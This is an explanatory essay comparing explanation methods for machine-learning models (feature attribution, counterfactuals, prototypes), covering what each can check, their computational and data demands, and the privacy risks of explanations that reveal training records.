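In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that a user needs several kinds of explanation because each helps to check something different. They picture each item as a point in a space with one axis per feature. Feature attribution shows which axes matter, counterfactuals show where the *decision boundary* lies (where the label changes), and prototypes show the *manifold*, the region where real data are found. For example, a counterfactual might propose a ten-year-old with a PhD, and a comparison with real people would show that no such applicant exists.

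These three questions are useful, but the methods don't divide neatly between them. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that some newer counterfactual methods search only populated regions. PCX uses attribution scores to assess whether an item is unusual, which prototypes are supposed to show. And in a nearest-prototype classifier, the prototypes determine the boundary, so if one class has a prototype at 2 and the other at 8, the label changes at 5.

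Showing a prototype doesn't reveal the data density around an item either. An item at 100 would still match the prototype at 8, so the user would see the same picture as for an item at 9. The user can tell that the item at 100 is far from the training data only by comparing its distance from the prototype with the normal distances for that class.

Attribution isn't a reliable check of the axes, at least for images. *Feature salience* (2026) describes an experiment with watermarks that were informative in one training set, uninformative in another and absent from a third. All the attribution methods tested gave the watermarks high importance in all three cases, apparently because watermarks stand out visually. Changing the feature and rerunning the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, is a safer check.

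### Data, privacy and effort

The approaches also make different practical demands:

| Approach | Needs training data? | Shows real records? | What the user inspects | Needs retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP or LIME | At most a sample for comparison | No | A score per feature | No |
| Similar training items | Yes | Yes, different ones for each query | Often three to five items | No |
| Part-prototype model | Yes | Usually pieces of them | Often ten or more matches | Usually |
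| Alike parts | Yes | Yes | One row with a few marked columns | No |
| PCX | Yes | Yes, as illustrations | Differences in concepts | No |
| Similar photographs with boxes | Yes | Yes | One or more pairs of boxes | No |

Methods that avoid retraining can still require a lot of computation. PCX has to process the training images of each class beforehand. Choosing prototypes with importance scores requires comparing every pair of training items, so ten times as much data means a hundred times as many comparisons. *COMIX* (2025), which uses attribution maps to match features between test and training images, reports a trade-off between the model's performance and the number of neighbours and features in the explanation.

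Showing real records also creates a privacy problem. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied explanations that show the most influential training records. Anyone who submits a person's record and gets the same record back knows that it was in the training data. When each explanation showed five records, this exposed 63% of the training records in a hospital dataset and 21% in an income dataset. In the hospital data it exposed every child under ten, though there were only about four of them in each training set of 2,000. Unusual records were often easier to expose, but not always. In the income data, the rate for Black people was 16%, below the overall rate of 21%.

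Those examples came from influence functions, so the percentages don't apply to prototypes. Showing the nearest training records could be worse, because a record is always its own nearest neighbour unless the software excludes exact copies. A fixed set of 20 prototypes would expose only 20 records, but to every user.

Attributions leak information too, though less directly. Shokri and colleagues could often tell from gradient scores whether an item had been in the training data, because scores tend to vary more for items near the decision boundary, and training pushes the boundary away from the training items. According to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), methods that alter the input resist such attacks better but may describe the model less accurately. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) notes that counterfactuals also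 leak whether an item was in the training data.

Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend synthetic prototypes with *differential privacy*, which adds enough random noise that no single person's record has much effect on the result. The generated prototypes of Borycki and colleagues avoid showing training images but lack this guarantee. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that the noise used in differential privacy can make explanations less faithful, and that adding it to the explanation itself produces a different explanation each time, even for the same input.

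### Choosing by the question

An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a particular column should start with feature attribution, because the scores narrow down which columns to change in a proper test. A counterfactual shows a refused applicant what to change, but it may put the applicant just over the decision boundary, where a small update to the model could reverse the approval. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest a prototypical part of an approved application as a safer target.

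Prototypes are better than feature attribution for judging whether a case resembles what the model has seen, provided the user is also told how far the case is from the prototype. They also let the user inspect a whole class at once. Dreyer and colleagues used prototypes to find tigers labelled as "tiger cat" and buses labelled as "passenger car" in ImageNet. Finding these mistakes by reading heat maps one photograph at a time would take far longer.

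Prototypes alone do not explain why the model matched two particular items; that also requires a method such as PRP or altering the photographs, as Nauta and colleagues do.
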